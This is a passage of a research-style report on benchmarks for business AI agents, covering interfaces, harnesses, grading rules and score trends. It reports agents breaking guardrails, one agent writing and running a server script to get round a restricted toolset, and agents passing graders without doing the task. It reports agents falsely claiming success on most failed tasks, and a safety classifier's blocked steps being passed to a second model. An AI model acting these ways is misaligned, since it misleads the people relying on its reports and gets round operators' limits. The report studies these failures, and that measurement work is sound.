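| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% | – |

The terminal agents were about as accurate as the browser agents, and clearly more accurate when both used Gemini. They also cost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, cost $0.56 per task with a terminal and $3.29 with a browser.

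The curated tools did badly partly because they did not cover all the tasks. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools but none for ordering from the catalogue or reading a dashboard, among other things, which made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. The tools were also too rigid. For example, a tool for creating an incident might accept only a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens. Even on the 444 tasks that all three kinds of agent could in principle complete, Sonnet scored 51.6% with curated tools and 72.7% with a terminal.

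The agent with the single API tool closed nearly all of the gap without a terminal or file storage. It was also the cheapest option, at $0.15 per task with Sonnet. Bechard and colleagues conclude that most of the terminal's advantage comes from unrestricted access to the API, and they blame catalogues of narrow tools rather than MCP itself. They expect a terminal to matter more in larger jobs, where an agent has to store long results or change many records at once.

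AutomationBench seems to show the opposite, since Gemini did better with Zapier's curated tools than with ordinary APIs. The results probably differ because Shepard and Salimans could choose the Zapier tools that each task required, whereas the public MCP servers lacked many of the necessary operations. Curated tools can make an API easier to use, but they don't help when an operation the task needs is missing.

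Direct access can also fail at tasks that are easy in a browser. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in a browser. The terminal agent found what looked like the right endpoint and received a success code, but nothing happened because the function depends on the browser's cookies. With Sonnet, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Opus did best on ServiceNow when it had both terminal and browser access, with a success rate of 83.0%.

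Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that typed tools are also easier to restrict and audit, but they recommend limiting the permissions of the agent's account rather than the commands the agent may type. They also show that a narrow set of tools gives less protection than it seems to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with curated tools had no tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to create a script on the server and then ran the script.

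The experiment does not show how agents would perform across services, because every task stays within one system and usually takes only a few API calls. An agent working across several services would need a general API tool for each one. It would have far fewer tools to choose from, but would have to know or discover every service's endpoints. Bechard and colleagues also gave terminal agents official documentation, which made almost no difference overall. With Sonnet, it raised scores by 4.7 points on the less common ERPNext and lowered them by 6.3 points on ServiceNow.

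Comparisons between interfaces can be misleading because agents don't always use the one they are given. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with a command line on one software task and found that only six of 21 runs used only the MCP tools provided. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-4.1 and o3 often tried Azure's command-line tools despite clear instructions to use MCP.

### A harness built for one environment

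*StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. A coding agent read records of GPT-5.4's attempts at some of AutomationBench's 100 public tasks in finance, then proposed changes to the prompts, tools or control loop. The system kept a change only if it improved the results. Changes could not include answers to specific tasks or use the grader's checks. The team reserved other tasks for a final test.

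Five changes were kept, including tools for editing spreadsheet rows without writing raw updates and tools for doing calculations with dates and money. New instructions also required the agent to interpret phrases such as "last week" relative to the simulated date and to review the situation before changing anything.

GPT-5.4's score rose from 57.1% to 83.2%, and it broke a guardrail in four tasks, down from 20. The average cost per task fell from $0.14 to $0.10. These scores measure the share of objectives achieved, with zero for any task in which the model breaks a guardrail, so they aren't comparable with AutomationBench's official pass rates.

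Scores rose by 29.3 points on the reserved tasks, compared with 23.0 on the tasks used to develop the harness, so the system had not just memorised solutions. But all 100 tasks share the same simulated services and a similar style, so some of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, which would not help in a real company.

The same harness, unchanged, also raised other models' scores. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 29.6% to 70.0%, and GPT-5.5 from 59.6% to 84.9%. The small model did better in the specialised harness than GPT-5.5 did in the ordinary one. Esakkiraja and colleagues could not separate the effects of the individual changes, but some of the changes were new tools, so part of the gain came from the interface.

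### Model, interface or harness

General-purpose harnesses also affect scores, though usually less. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In OfficePrism, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness, with the same interface, was 8.6 points. The median difference between search and full schemas was only 1.1 points, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because gains and losses partly cancel out in the second.

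*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) assigns the model a much larger role. It analyses scores from many benchmarks with the equation

sᵢⱼ = β_model(i) + β_harness(i) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the score of configuration i on benchmark j, the β terms are the effects of its model and harness, uⱼ reflects how hard the benchmark is, and εᵢⱼ is what remains unexplained. The estimated effects of the best and worst models differ by 0.451, and those of the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, so the range for models is 5.2 times as large.

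This is compatible with the StarHarness result. The equation gives each harness a single effect across all benchmarks, so most of the benefit of a harness that suits only one environment would fall into the unexplained remainder. A harness designed for a particular set of services can make a large difference on those services even if general-purpose harnesses differ little on average.

AutomationBench's official ranking uses the same interface and harness for every model, so readers can reasonably attribute score differences to the models. A different interface could still change the order. Within each of OfficePrism's five harnesses, the models' ranks with search correlated with their ranks with full schemas at 0.64 to 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order.

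A score depends on the whole configuration, not just the model. GPT-5.4-mini's 29.6% in finance was a poor measure of what the model could do, since a different harness more than doubled it. Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. AutomationBench and Agent-Diff differ in their tasks, interfaces and harnesses, so when a model scores higher on one, the scores alone can't establish which difference was responsible.

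## How success is graded

Most cross-service benchmarks grade the state of the records when the agent finishes rather than the tool calls it made.

### Why a list of expected calls is not enough

In AutomationBench's scheduling task, the agent can check the Zoom meetings, the calendar, the inbox and the policy spreadsheet in any of 24 orders. It can then rename the losing meeting and post to Slack in either order. That makes 48 correct sequences, not counting those with repeated searches or faulty calls that the agent corrects. A grader that accepted only one of these sequences would reject the other 47. Shepard and Salimans therefore don't grade the sequence of calls. An agent that updates a sales lead five times instead of once gets the same score, and the extra updates affect only the cost reported alongside the score.

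An agent can also make valid calls and still fail the task. In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 scenarios in a simulated mailbox with a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 calls, and 99.7% of them ran without an API failure, but it passed only 33.5% of the scenarios. The first rate counts calls and the second counts scenarios, and one bad call can spoil a whole scenario. Still, in 94.7% of the scenarios the model made at least one call and none of its calls failed. Calls that ran could still retrieve the wrong messages, apply an incomplete filter or do only part of the job. Newer models would probably pass more scenarios.

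The same problem appears in Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in which the agent serves a simulated customer or employee. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how many of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models would have looked successful to a weaker grader. In 85% of them, the agent ended normally with a final reply. In 81%, it had also made at least one call that can change records. In 67%, both were true and the last tool response contained no error. A grader that relied on these three signs would therefore have passed two thirds of the failures.

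### Comparing the records before and after

Pysklo and colleagues give a formal account of end-state grading in Agent-Diff. They treat each service as a database in which every type of record, such as a message or a file, has its own table. Every record has a primary key, an identifier that stays the same when other fields change. The harness copies the tables before the agent starts and again after it stops. For a table T, the differences are

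Δ_add = T_after \ T_before

Δ_del = T_before \ T_after

Δ_mod = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

where the backslash means "without", x is a record before the run, x′ is the same record afterwards, and pk is its primary key. The first two lines only work as intended if the comparison goes by primary key. If it used whole records, a deal with a new stage would count as a deletion and an addition as well as a modification.

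Agent-Diff's own tasks each stay within one service, but the method extends to several if the harness compares the tables of all of them. Suppose a user says that Alder Foods has signed, and asks the agent to mark the deal as won and post its amount in the chat channel for the customer's region. The agent has to read the region in the CRM to choose the channel. Before the run, the two services contain these records:

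```
CRM, deals
  d1   Alder Foods    open   40,000   North
  d2   Alder Farms    open   25,000   South
Chat, messages
  m1   #deals-north   "Forecast call moved to 3 pm"
```

After a correct run, they contain these:

```
CRM, deals
  d1   Alder Foods    won    40,000   North
  d2   Alder Farms    open   25,000   South
Chat, messages
  m1   #deals-north   "Forecast call moved to 3 pm"
  m2   #deals-north   "Alder Foods won: 40,000"
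```

The differences are

Δ_add = {m2}, Δ_del = ∅, Δ_mod = {(d1, d1′)}

An assertion in Agent-Diff has four parts: the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields, and the number of records that must match. Two assertions are enough here:

```
updated   deals      id = d1, stage = won                     1 record
added     messages   channel = #deals-north, text contains
                     "40,000"                                 1 record
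```

The check requires exactly one matching message because an agent might post the message twice. A check for at least one match would accept the duplicate.

Pysklo and colleagues add what they call a closed-world invariant. Every change must either match an assertion or affect only fields the task explicitly ignores, such as the time of the last update. Any other change fails the attempt, even one the task writer didn't anticipate. If the agent also marks Alder Farms as won, Δ_mod contains the pair (d2, d2′), which matches no assertion, so the attempt fails even though both requested changes are correct.

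### Damage that nobody listed

AutomationBench's guardrails are instead a list of specific things that must not happen. Shepard and Salimans include them partly to stop an agent from emailing the whole company in the hope of reaching the right person. Damage outside the list goes undetected. In the scheduling task, for example, none of the published checks covers the 9:00 team stand-up on the calendar. An agent could delete it and still pass, unless the actual task has checks that the simplified published version leaves out.

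Thinkingbox compares the whole final database with the expected one. Li and colleagues report that 43.3% of the failed attempts had at least one extra change or side effect. Many of these attempts had other faults too, so a grader that didn't compare the whole database would still have caught some of them.

The closed-world rule has drawbacks too. An agent fails if it adds a useful note to the customer's record. In software such as ServiceNow, where one update can trigger dozens of others, the task's author would have to explain or exempt every automatic change. The rule also works better for tasks with one correct result. Li and colleagues allow each Thinkingbox task only one correct final state and exclude tasks with several defensible outcomes. A list of guardrails can accommodate such tasks more easily, but it catches only the errors its author anticipated.

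Comparing records also doesn't detect steps that leave them unchanged, such as reading a file the agent had no reason to open or attempting a forbidden payment that the service blocks. Zapier ignores the agent's final reply to the user, so a correct set of records passes even if the agent describes it wrongly.

### Checking actions and their order

*CRM-Agent-Bench* covers some of these gaps by grading the process along with the result. Each of its 555 tasks has a contract, a set of checks drawn from six families:

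| What the grader checks | Tasks with such a check |
|---|---|
| Required actions | 529 |
| The arguments of calls | 493 |
| The order of calls | 164 |
| The content of the agent's replies | 402 |
| The expected final state | 180 |
| Forbidden actions, arguments or changes | 165 |

If D is the set of checks in a task's contract and each check c equals 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, the result is

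Y = ∏ c, for all c in D

so a single failed check makes Y zero. The order checks are looser than a comparison with a full reference sequence. Most look for the required calls as a subsequence, which lets the agent make unrelated calls in between.

One argument for grading the process is that some business rules restrict what an agent may attempt. In a payments task, a user wants to transfer money from a frozen account. If the agent tries the transfer and the service rejects it, the balances stay the same and a state comparison shows no error. *CRM-Agent-Bench* still counts the attempt as a failure, which is sensible because another service might allow the transfer.

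Process checks are not enough on their own either. In one recorded attempt, the agent checked out a $15.50 purchase twice. It passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order. Only the state check revealed the mistake, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the final state. In the other 355, the grader relies on the calls and replies, so it may reject an agent that gets the right result with a different tool. Wrong or missing actions were the largest category of failure for all 16 systems tested, but this category may include some valid alternatives, which the totals don't separate from real mistakes. The risk of rejecting a valid alternative is small where only one tool can do a job, but it would be larger in an environment like AutomationBench, where several endpoints can produce the same record.

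### Grading what the agent writes

A program can easily check an amount or a recipient but is poor at judging an explanation. AutomationBench mostly avoids the problem by looking for exact strings in messages. Other suites use a language model as a judge, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria the work must meet).

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the judge receives the user's instruction, the criteria and the agent's visible replies. It must quote evidence for each decision, and a program checks that the quoted words appear in the conversation. The judge cannot overrule a failed check on actions or records, which limits the harm from a bad judgement. For example, an agent that did not issue a required refund cannot pass by writing a persuasive reply.

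EmailBench gives its judge more power. Singh and colleagues use 258 programmatic checks and 211 rubrics. Where a scenario has both, its score is

s = ½ s_static + ½ s_LLM

where s_static is the average result of the programmatic checks and s_LLM is the average from the judge. A scenario passes if s is at least 0.5 and no check marked as critical fails. An agent that fails every programmatic check can therefore still pass if the judge gives it full marks and none of the failed checks was critical. In 43 scenarios, the judge decides alone. It also sees only a shortened record of the agent's calls, so it cannot verify every action.

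When agents produce documents, there may be no practical alternative to using models as judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which agents work on business projects that last several simulated weeks and submit files such as reports and spreadsheets. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the judging, to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family. Some criteria are graded pass or fail, while for analytical quality and presentation a judge compares two agents' submissions and picks the better one. In the pass-or-fail checks, the judges see the submitted files but not the sources they cite, and are told not to fail a citation just because they can't open the source. An agent could therefore pass even if it cites a real document for something the document doesn't contain. A separate legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA,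 checks for this kind of error more directly, giving a task no credit if the judges find a material hallucination.

A model used as a judge may also score its own output too highly. Singh and colleagues ran their judge on the same endpoint as the configuration they label GPT-5 and did not measure this possible bias. Any such bias can't have decided the ranking, because that configuration came last of the eight.

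### From assertions to a score

Once the grader has checked each assertion, a rule has to turn the results into a number. If a task has m assertions and each passes independently with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is pᵐ. With p = 0.94, six assertions give

0.94⁶ ≈ 0.69

so an agent that gets 94% of the details right completes about 69% of the tasks. AutomationBench's private tasks average about 18 assertions, and 0.94¹⁸ is only about 0.33. Real failures are not independent, though. An agent that picks the wrong customer may fail several assertions at once, and such clustering leaves more tasks without any failure than the formula predicts.

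Zapier reports strict success, which is 1 if every assertion passes and 0 otherwise. Artificial Analysis uses the same private tasks and assertions but first separates the guardrails from the objectives, which the agent must make true. A task's score is then

score = 0, if the agent breaks any guardrail

score = objectives completed / objectives in the task, otherwise

A task that ends in an error also scores zero. Breaking one guardrail removes all credit for the task, so further violations don't lower the score.

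The Alder Foods task shows how much scores can differ between grading rules. Suppose the task has two objectives, the deal's new stage and the correct message, and one guardrail, that no message goes to #deals-south. The fourth column gives the plain share of assertions passed, which Zapier uses only for diagnosis and training. Agent-Diff's score is the share of its two assertions that hold, or zero if any change is unexplained.

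| What the agent leaves behind | Strict success | Artificial Analysis's rule | Share of assertions | Agent-Diff's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | Pass | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deal won, but no message | Fail | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Deal won, but the message has the wrong amount | Fail | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Everything correct, plus a copy in #deals-south | Fail | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Everything correct, but Alder Farms also marked as won | Pass | 100% | 100% | 0% |
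| Nothing | Fail | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The third row follows from a literal reading of Agent-Diff's rule. A message with the wrong amount matches no assertion, so it counts as an unexplained change. An agent can therefore get partial credit if it omits a required change, but not if it writes something wrong. That seems reasonable for business records, where a missing message is usually easier to fix than a false one.

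The plain share of assertions passed is a poor headline figure because, as the last row shows, an agent gets a third of the credit for doing nothing. Counting only violations also rewards inaction. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, two small Gemma 3 models average 0.00 guardrail violations per task, a score that a model can easily get by changing little.

The choice of rule has a large effect on published results. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives, but Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 48.6% because it had broken guardrails in some tasks. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon had completed 94% of the objectives and scored 79.3%. Zapier's strict scores for the same model and effort setting were 59% in sales and 68% in marketing. No overall strict score appears beside these figures, but the best results by any model in each of Zapier's six domains average 58%.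 Most of the gap between Artificial Analysis's score and the strict scores probably comes from tasks where the agent broke no guardrail but missed an objective or two.

The grading rule can also change how models rank. On Agent-Diff, Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash, 74.9 to 73.8, but passed only 52% of the tasks outright, compared with 67% for Gemini. The score adds up assertions over the whole benchmark, so tasks with many assertions count for more, while the pass rate counts every task equally.

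Strict success is closest to what a company needs if nobody will check the agent's work. Partial credit is more useful for comparing weak models, which might all score close to zero on the strict measure, and for finding where they fail.

### One attempt or twenty

A model's answers vary between attempts, so an agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Suppose a benchmark has M tasks and the agent attempts each one n times, succeeding cᵢ times on task i. Then pass@1, the chance of success in a single attempt, is

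pass@1 = (1/M) Σᵢ cᵢ / n

The stricter measure pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Its standard estimator comes from τ-bench:

pass^k = (1/M) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 50%.

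The simpler formula (cᵢ/n)ᵏ overestimates reliability on average, and the error grows with k. It gives 56% in the same example. After 19 successes in 20 attempts, it gives a pass^20 of 36%, while the standard estimator gives zero because one attempt failed. Li and colleagues prefer the simpler formula because it can still distinguish between models that rarely succeed.

On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If it had the same chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, pass^20 would be

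0.665²⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The actual figure is far higher because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 attempts and 106 in none. These 106 tasks account for about 62% of its failed attempts. Trying again would do little to help with them, but they are not impossible. Kimi K3 failed only 31 tasks in all 20 attempts, so it must have solved at least 75 of the 106 at least once.

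Two models can have similar average scores but very different reliability. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had pass@1 scores of 58.3% and 57.4%, but Astra passed 231 tasks every time and Kimi only 68. Kimi did much better on pass@20, the share of tasks solved in at least one of 20 attempts, with 94% to Astra's 71%. A high pass@20 is useful if someone can recognise the correct attempt and discard the others. In a live CRM, each failed attempt may already have changed records or sent messages, so pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed, is more relevant.

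Li and colleagues say they used the simpler formula for all their pass^20 figures, but 47.53% is 241 out of 507, which is what the standard estimator gives. They report 30.62% for GPT-5.4, although it passed only 128 tasks (25.2%) every time. The number of tasks each model passed every time is a fairer comparison than the two reported percentages.

Some Thinkingbox tasks require more than one service. The benchmark has five fictional companies, each with between 3 and 18 backend systems. In one task, an employee asks for more access to an administration panel. The agent has to find his role in Workday, a personnel system, and then check and change his access in Okta, which controls logins. Li and colleagues' scores combine such tasks with those that need only one system. The simulated user's wording also varies between attempts, which may account for part of the agent's unreliability.

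AutomationBench runs each task once, so its scores don't measure pass^k. Its overall score is stable from run to run, but individual results can change even when the total doesn't. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two successive rounds, but between rounds 15 tasks went from fail to pass and 15 from pass to fail.

### When the grader is wrong

A fixed check can reject correct work. In AutomationBench's fire-drill task, one assertion requires the Slack message to contain the string "Due: 2026-02-18". According to the published request, the agent only has to let the channel know once the task exists. A message that gives the due date as February 18 would be just as clear to colleagues but would fail the check, which is a mistake unless another instruction prescribes the format.

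Strict success makes such errors more costly. Suppose each assertion wrongly rejects correct work in just 0.5% of cases. With 18 independent assertions, the chance that a perfect attempt fails is

1 − 0.995¹⁸ ≈ 0.086

or nearly 9%. Small faults in the assertions could therefore keep even a perfect agent well below 100%, and they matter more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

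An agent can also pass despite making a mistake. In the scheduling task, the user wants to know which meeting kept its slot. The published checks on the Slack message look for the title of the strategy session and the two identifiers. An agent that renamed the right meeting but told the user that the other one had kept its slot would still pass, because its message would contain all three strings. Similarly, the grader in 477 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks checks only the records, so an agent can pass if it issues the right refund but tells the customer that it has refused.

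In EmailBench, nearly half of the programmatic checks just look for certain words in the agent's answer. Others confirm that something exists, such as a folder, but not that the agent moved the right messages into it. Singh and colleagues identified 54 scenarios that needed tools or user accounts the agents did not have, or were labelled as needing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1% of these and 28.3% of the rest. Lenient grading may partly explain the gap, since the judge decides alone in a larger share of the 54, but the kinds of task also differ.

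The environment can mislead an agent that tries to check its own work. EmailBench records changes in a separate log, but searches of the mailbox still return the original messages. Because of this fault in the simulation, an agent that moves an email and then looks for it may find it in the old folder, reasonably conclude that the move failed, and try again.

Agents can also exploit gaps in the grader to get a score without doing the task, so developers need to read successful attempts as well as failed ones.

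Running a reference solution tests only whether a grader accepts correct work. Testing whether it also rejects wrong work requires giving it results that should fail. Li and colleagues' reviewers checked whether each Thinkingbox grader rejected such results, including when the agent did nothing. They also looked for ambiguous requests and brittle checks in the full records of agents' attempts. They changed a task only when a record exposed a defect, and not because of a low pass rate alone, since a hard task and a broken one can produce the same score.

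## What agents score and how they fail

Zapier has used strict success as its headline score throughout 2026, and the best published overall score rose from 9.9% in April to 51.3% in October. Agents have become much better at completing the steps of a task, but they still break rules and seldom notice when their work is wrong.

### AutomationBench from April to December

Claude Opus 4.7 led the April ranking by Shepard and Salimans, solving 9.9% of the tasks at $1.80 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close behind, solving 9.6% at $0.54. GPT-5.4 solved 7.6% when it reasoned at length before acting, but only 1.2% with reasoning switched off, at a tenth of the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is smaller than Opus and its tokens are cheaper, but it used so many more of them that it cost slightly more per task than Opus, and it solved only 5.3%.

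| Month in 2026 | Model | Overall strict score |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 as a fallback | 31.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 51.3% |

The September figures appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement. The June and October figures come from the model directory LLM Reference, which took June's from Anthropic's launch table and October's from Zapier's leaderboard. No model had passed 40% before Astra, according to a post by Zapier's Wade Foster that appears in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*.

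Foster and OpenAI agree on Astra's score, but for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Foster's post gives 28.8% and OpenAI's table gives 18.1%. Scores usually vary by about one point between runs, so chance can't explain the gap. The two may have used different settings or versions of the benchmark. Astra's improvement over Sol is therefore either 13 or 23 points, depending on the source. The two published scores for Fable 5, however, hardly differ. Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users* gives 17.1%, from Anthropic's September tests.

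Zapier lists Fable 5.1 at 31.4% on the current version of the benchmark, 1.0.6. This matches its September score, so the scores since then probably come from one version, unless Zapier carried the older result over. The April and June scores may not be strictly comparable with them. Corrections to faulty tasks are unlikely to explain most of a fivefold increase, but they could explain several percentage points of it.

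Scores on the 600 public tasks should be listed separately from scores on the private tasks, which Shepard and Salimans made harder. LLM Reference gives Nanbeige4.3-33B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, 54.2% on the public tasks. That score isn't directly comparable with Gemini 4 Argon's 51.3%, which is from the private set.

### Scores that belong to two models

Some of the Claude results combine two models. A safety classifier, a program that screens requests for possible misuse, blocks some of Fable 5.1's steps, and Opus 5 then carries them out. The pair solved about 206 of the 657 tasks, but Opus 5 took over in 260 of the 657, so we can't tell how many Fable 5.1 would have solved alone. Opus 5 scored 26.9% by itself. The published cost covers only Fable 5.1's share of the work, and Zapier leaves the pair out of its rankings by domain.

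For newer models, Zapier uses the provider's own default fallback. It ran Claude Fable 5.2 with the fallback on every request, but for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 it reran only the tasks that had triggered a refusal.

How an evaluator treats refusals can change a model's rank. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares several independent tests of Fable 5. The model ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts Fable 5 refused, but dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The combined score is most relevant to a company that uses the model with the same fallback, and is of little use for comparing the models themselves.

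### The domains in December

By early December, Google's models held first place in five of the six domains. For each domain, Zapier uses the score from each model's best-performing effort setting.

| Domain | Best model | Score | Next best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 64% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% |
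| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% | Gemini 4 Argon | 58% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% | Gemini 4 Argon | 45% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% | Gemini 4 Argon | 39% |

The best scores in the six domains average 58%, so no single model can have done much better than that overall. Many of the gaps between models are too small to matter, because each domain has only a little over 100 tasks. The leads in Sales and Support amount to about one task each. Each score is also the best of several effort settings, which adds some luck. Neon did best in Operations at its lowest setting and in Sales at its highest, which suggests that extra reasoning doesn't help reliably on these tasks.

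### Artificial Analysis's separate series

Artificial Analysis gives partial credit on the same private tasks, so its scores are much higher than Zapier's and are not part of the same series. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9.6% of the tasks under Zapier's strict rule in April but scored about 38% with partial credit in July.

In Artificial Analysis's July ranking, Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 48.5%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 42.6% and GPT-5.5 42.1%. Fable 5 handed about 18% of its tasks to Opus 4.8, which probably explains their similar scores. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2, scored 27.8%. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led the ranking with 79.3%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 77.8%.

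Subtracting each model's score from the share of objectives it completed gives a rough idea of how much credit it lost by breaking rules:

Fable 5: 73 − 48.6 ≈ 24 points

Neon: 94 − 79.3 ≈ 15 points

Missed objectives fell from 27% for July's leader to 6% for November's leader, Neon, while the loss from broken guardrails fell only from about 24 points to 15. Most of Neon's remaining loss on this measure therefore comes from forbidden actions, whereas July's leader lost about as much from missed objectives as from broken guardrails.

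Every model broke guardrails in July. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.46 violations per task, Opus 4.8 0.55, GPT-5.5 0.66 and Qwen3.7 Plus 1.26. Artificial Analysis also measures objectives completed per violation, which was 15.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.5 for Opus 4.8.

The hardest domains seem to have changed too. Across the models in the July test, agents completed about a third of the objectives in Finance and about 60% in Support and Operations. In Zapier's December ranking, Finance is close to the top and Support is second from the bottom. The July figures average many models and give partial credit, while the December figures show the best model under the strict rule, so we can't subtract one from the other. Grading may explain part of the reversal. If Support tasks require many separate changes, agents could complete most of the objectives but few whole tasks. But the best model now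 fully completes 65% of Finance tasks, so Finance is no longer as hard for agents as it was in July.

### Other cross-service suites

APEX-Agents tests agents on multi-hour jobs in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The agents work with Google's office applications and are scored by pass@1. On June 9, 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 49.6%, ahead of Fable 5 with 45.0% and Opus 4.8 with 42.5%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor develops the benchmark and hires professionals to write tasks for AI models.

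By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5% and Opus 5.5 had reached 73.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The margins of error are almost five points either way, so it is uncertain which model is ahead. Mercor had also moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, and none of the five leading models in June was still in the top five in September. It is therefore unclear how much of the 26-point rise comes from better models and how much from the new version.

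In APEX-Accounting, a separate Mercor benchmark, agents work across accounting software, spreadsheets and PDF files. Opus 5.5 led in late September with 61.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 61.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 57.9%. An agent's rank can evidently change with the kind of cross-service work, since Astra was ten points ahead of Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench.

The Tool Decathlon also reports pass@1 for its 108 tasks and uses programs to check the results. When Li and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 38.6%. By June 2026, according to Agentpedia, Fable 5 had reached 61.7% and Opus 4.8 59.9%, a difference of about two tasks. Fable 5 scored 17.4% on AutomationBench in the same month. Both suites require agents to combine services, so benchmarks that share this requirement can differ widely in difficulty.

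### The common failures

Shepard and Salimans found several recurring mistakes in the April attempts. The first is giving up when a general search returns nothing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, describe a more damaging version in EntCollabBench, a simulated company in which specialised agents share the work. When an agent had to update an existing incident (the record of an IT fault), it sometimes searched by the wrong identifier, found nothing and created a new incident. This left two records of one fault, with the original still out of date. Several models made this mistake.

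Agents also search only the service where the information would usually be. In the Meridian task, for example, an agent might look for the routing policy in the shared documents and never open the inbox.

An agent given a long list, such as 12 emails or eight leads, often processes some items correctly, skips the rest, and then writes a summary as if it had processed them all. For example, it might update six of eight leads and announce on Slack that the leads are up to date. Checking the six updates would not reveal the omission, so the agent would have to compare its work with the original list.

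Some agents take the right actions but *paraphrase required content*. In the scheduling task, the user asks for a Slack summary that includes the identifiers of both meetings. "The product review has moved, and the strategy session keeps its slot" is true and easy to read, but it fails because a colleague couldn't use it to find either record. Some failures of this kind aren't the agent's fault, as the date check in the fire-drill task shows.

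An agent can also *break a rule while meeting the goal*. Suppose it renames the right meeting, posts a correct summary to #ops-updates and then posts the same summary to #general so that everyone sees it. It has completed every objective, but it gets no credit because the extra message breaks a guardrail.

Missing data, unfinished lists and paraphrases all count as missed objectives, and the leading models now miss only about 6% of objectives. These failures must have become less common as a group, although Artificial Analysis doesn't break the 6% down by cause. Rule-breaking has declined more slowly. OpenAI reports a sharper fall on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, from unwanted outcomes 22.0% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Those tasks are not cross-service business workflows, so the result is only indirect evidence about AutomationBench's guardrails.

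### False completion

In April, agents that failed a task usually reported success. Shepard and Salimans found this false completion in 72% of Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's.

For anyone who relies on an agent, it's more useful to know how often a report of success is true. Let s be the share of tasks the agent solves and f the share of its failures that it reports as done. If it also reports every real success, the share of its reports that are true is

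s / (s + f(1 − s))

Assuming that the percentages apply to the same runs as the April scores, the results are:

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures reported as done | Reports of success that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | 72% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 91% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 84% | 9% |

About nine in ten reports of success were wrong. That share falls as agents solve more tasks, even if they become no better at recognising their failures. Gemini 4 Argon solved 51.3% of tasks. If it reported 80% of its failures as successes, about 57% of its reports of success would be true, and a manager would still have to check every one.

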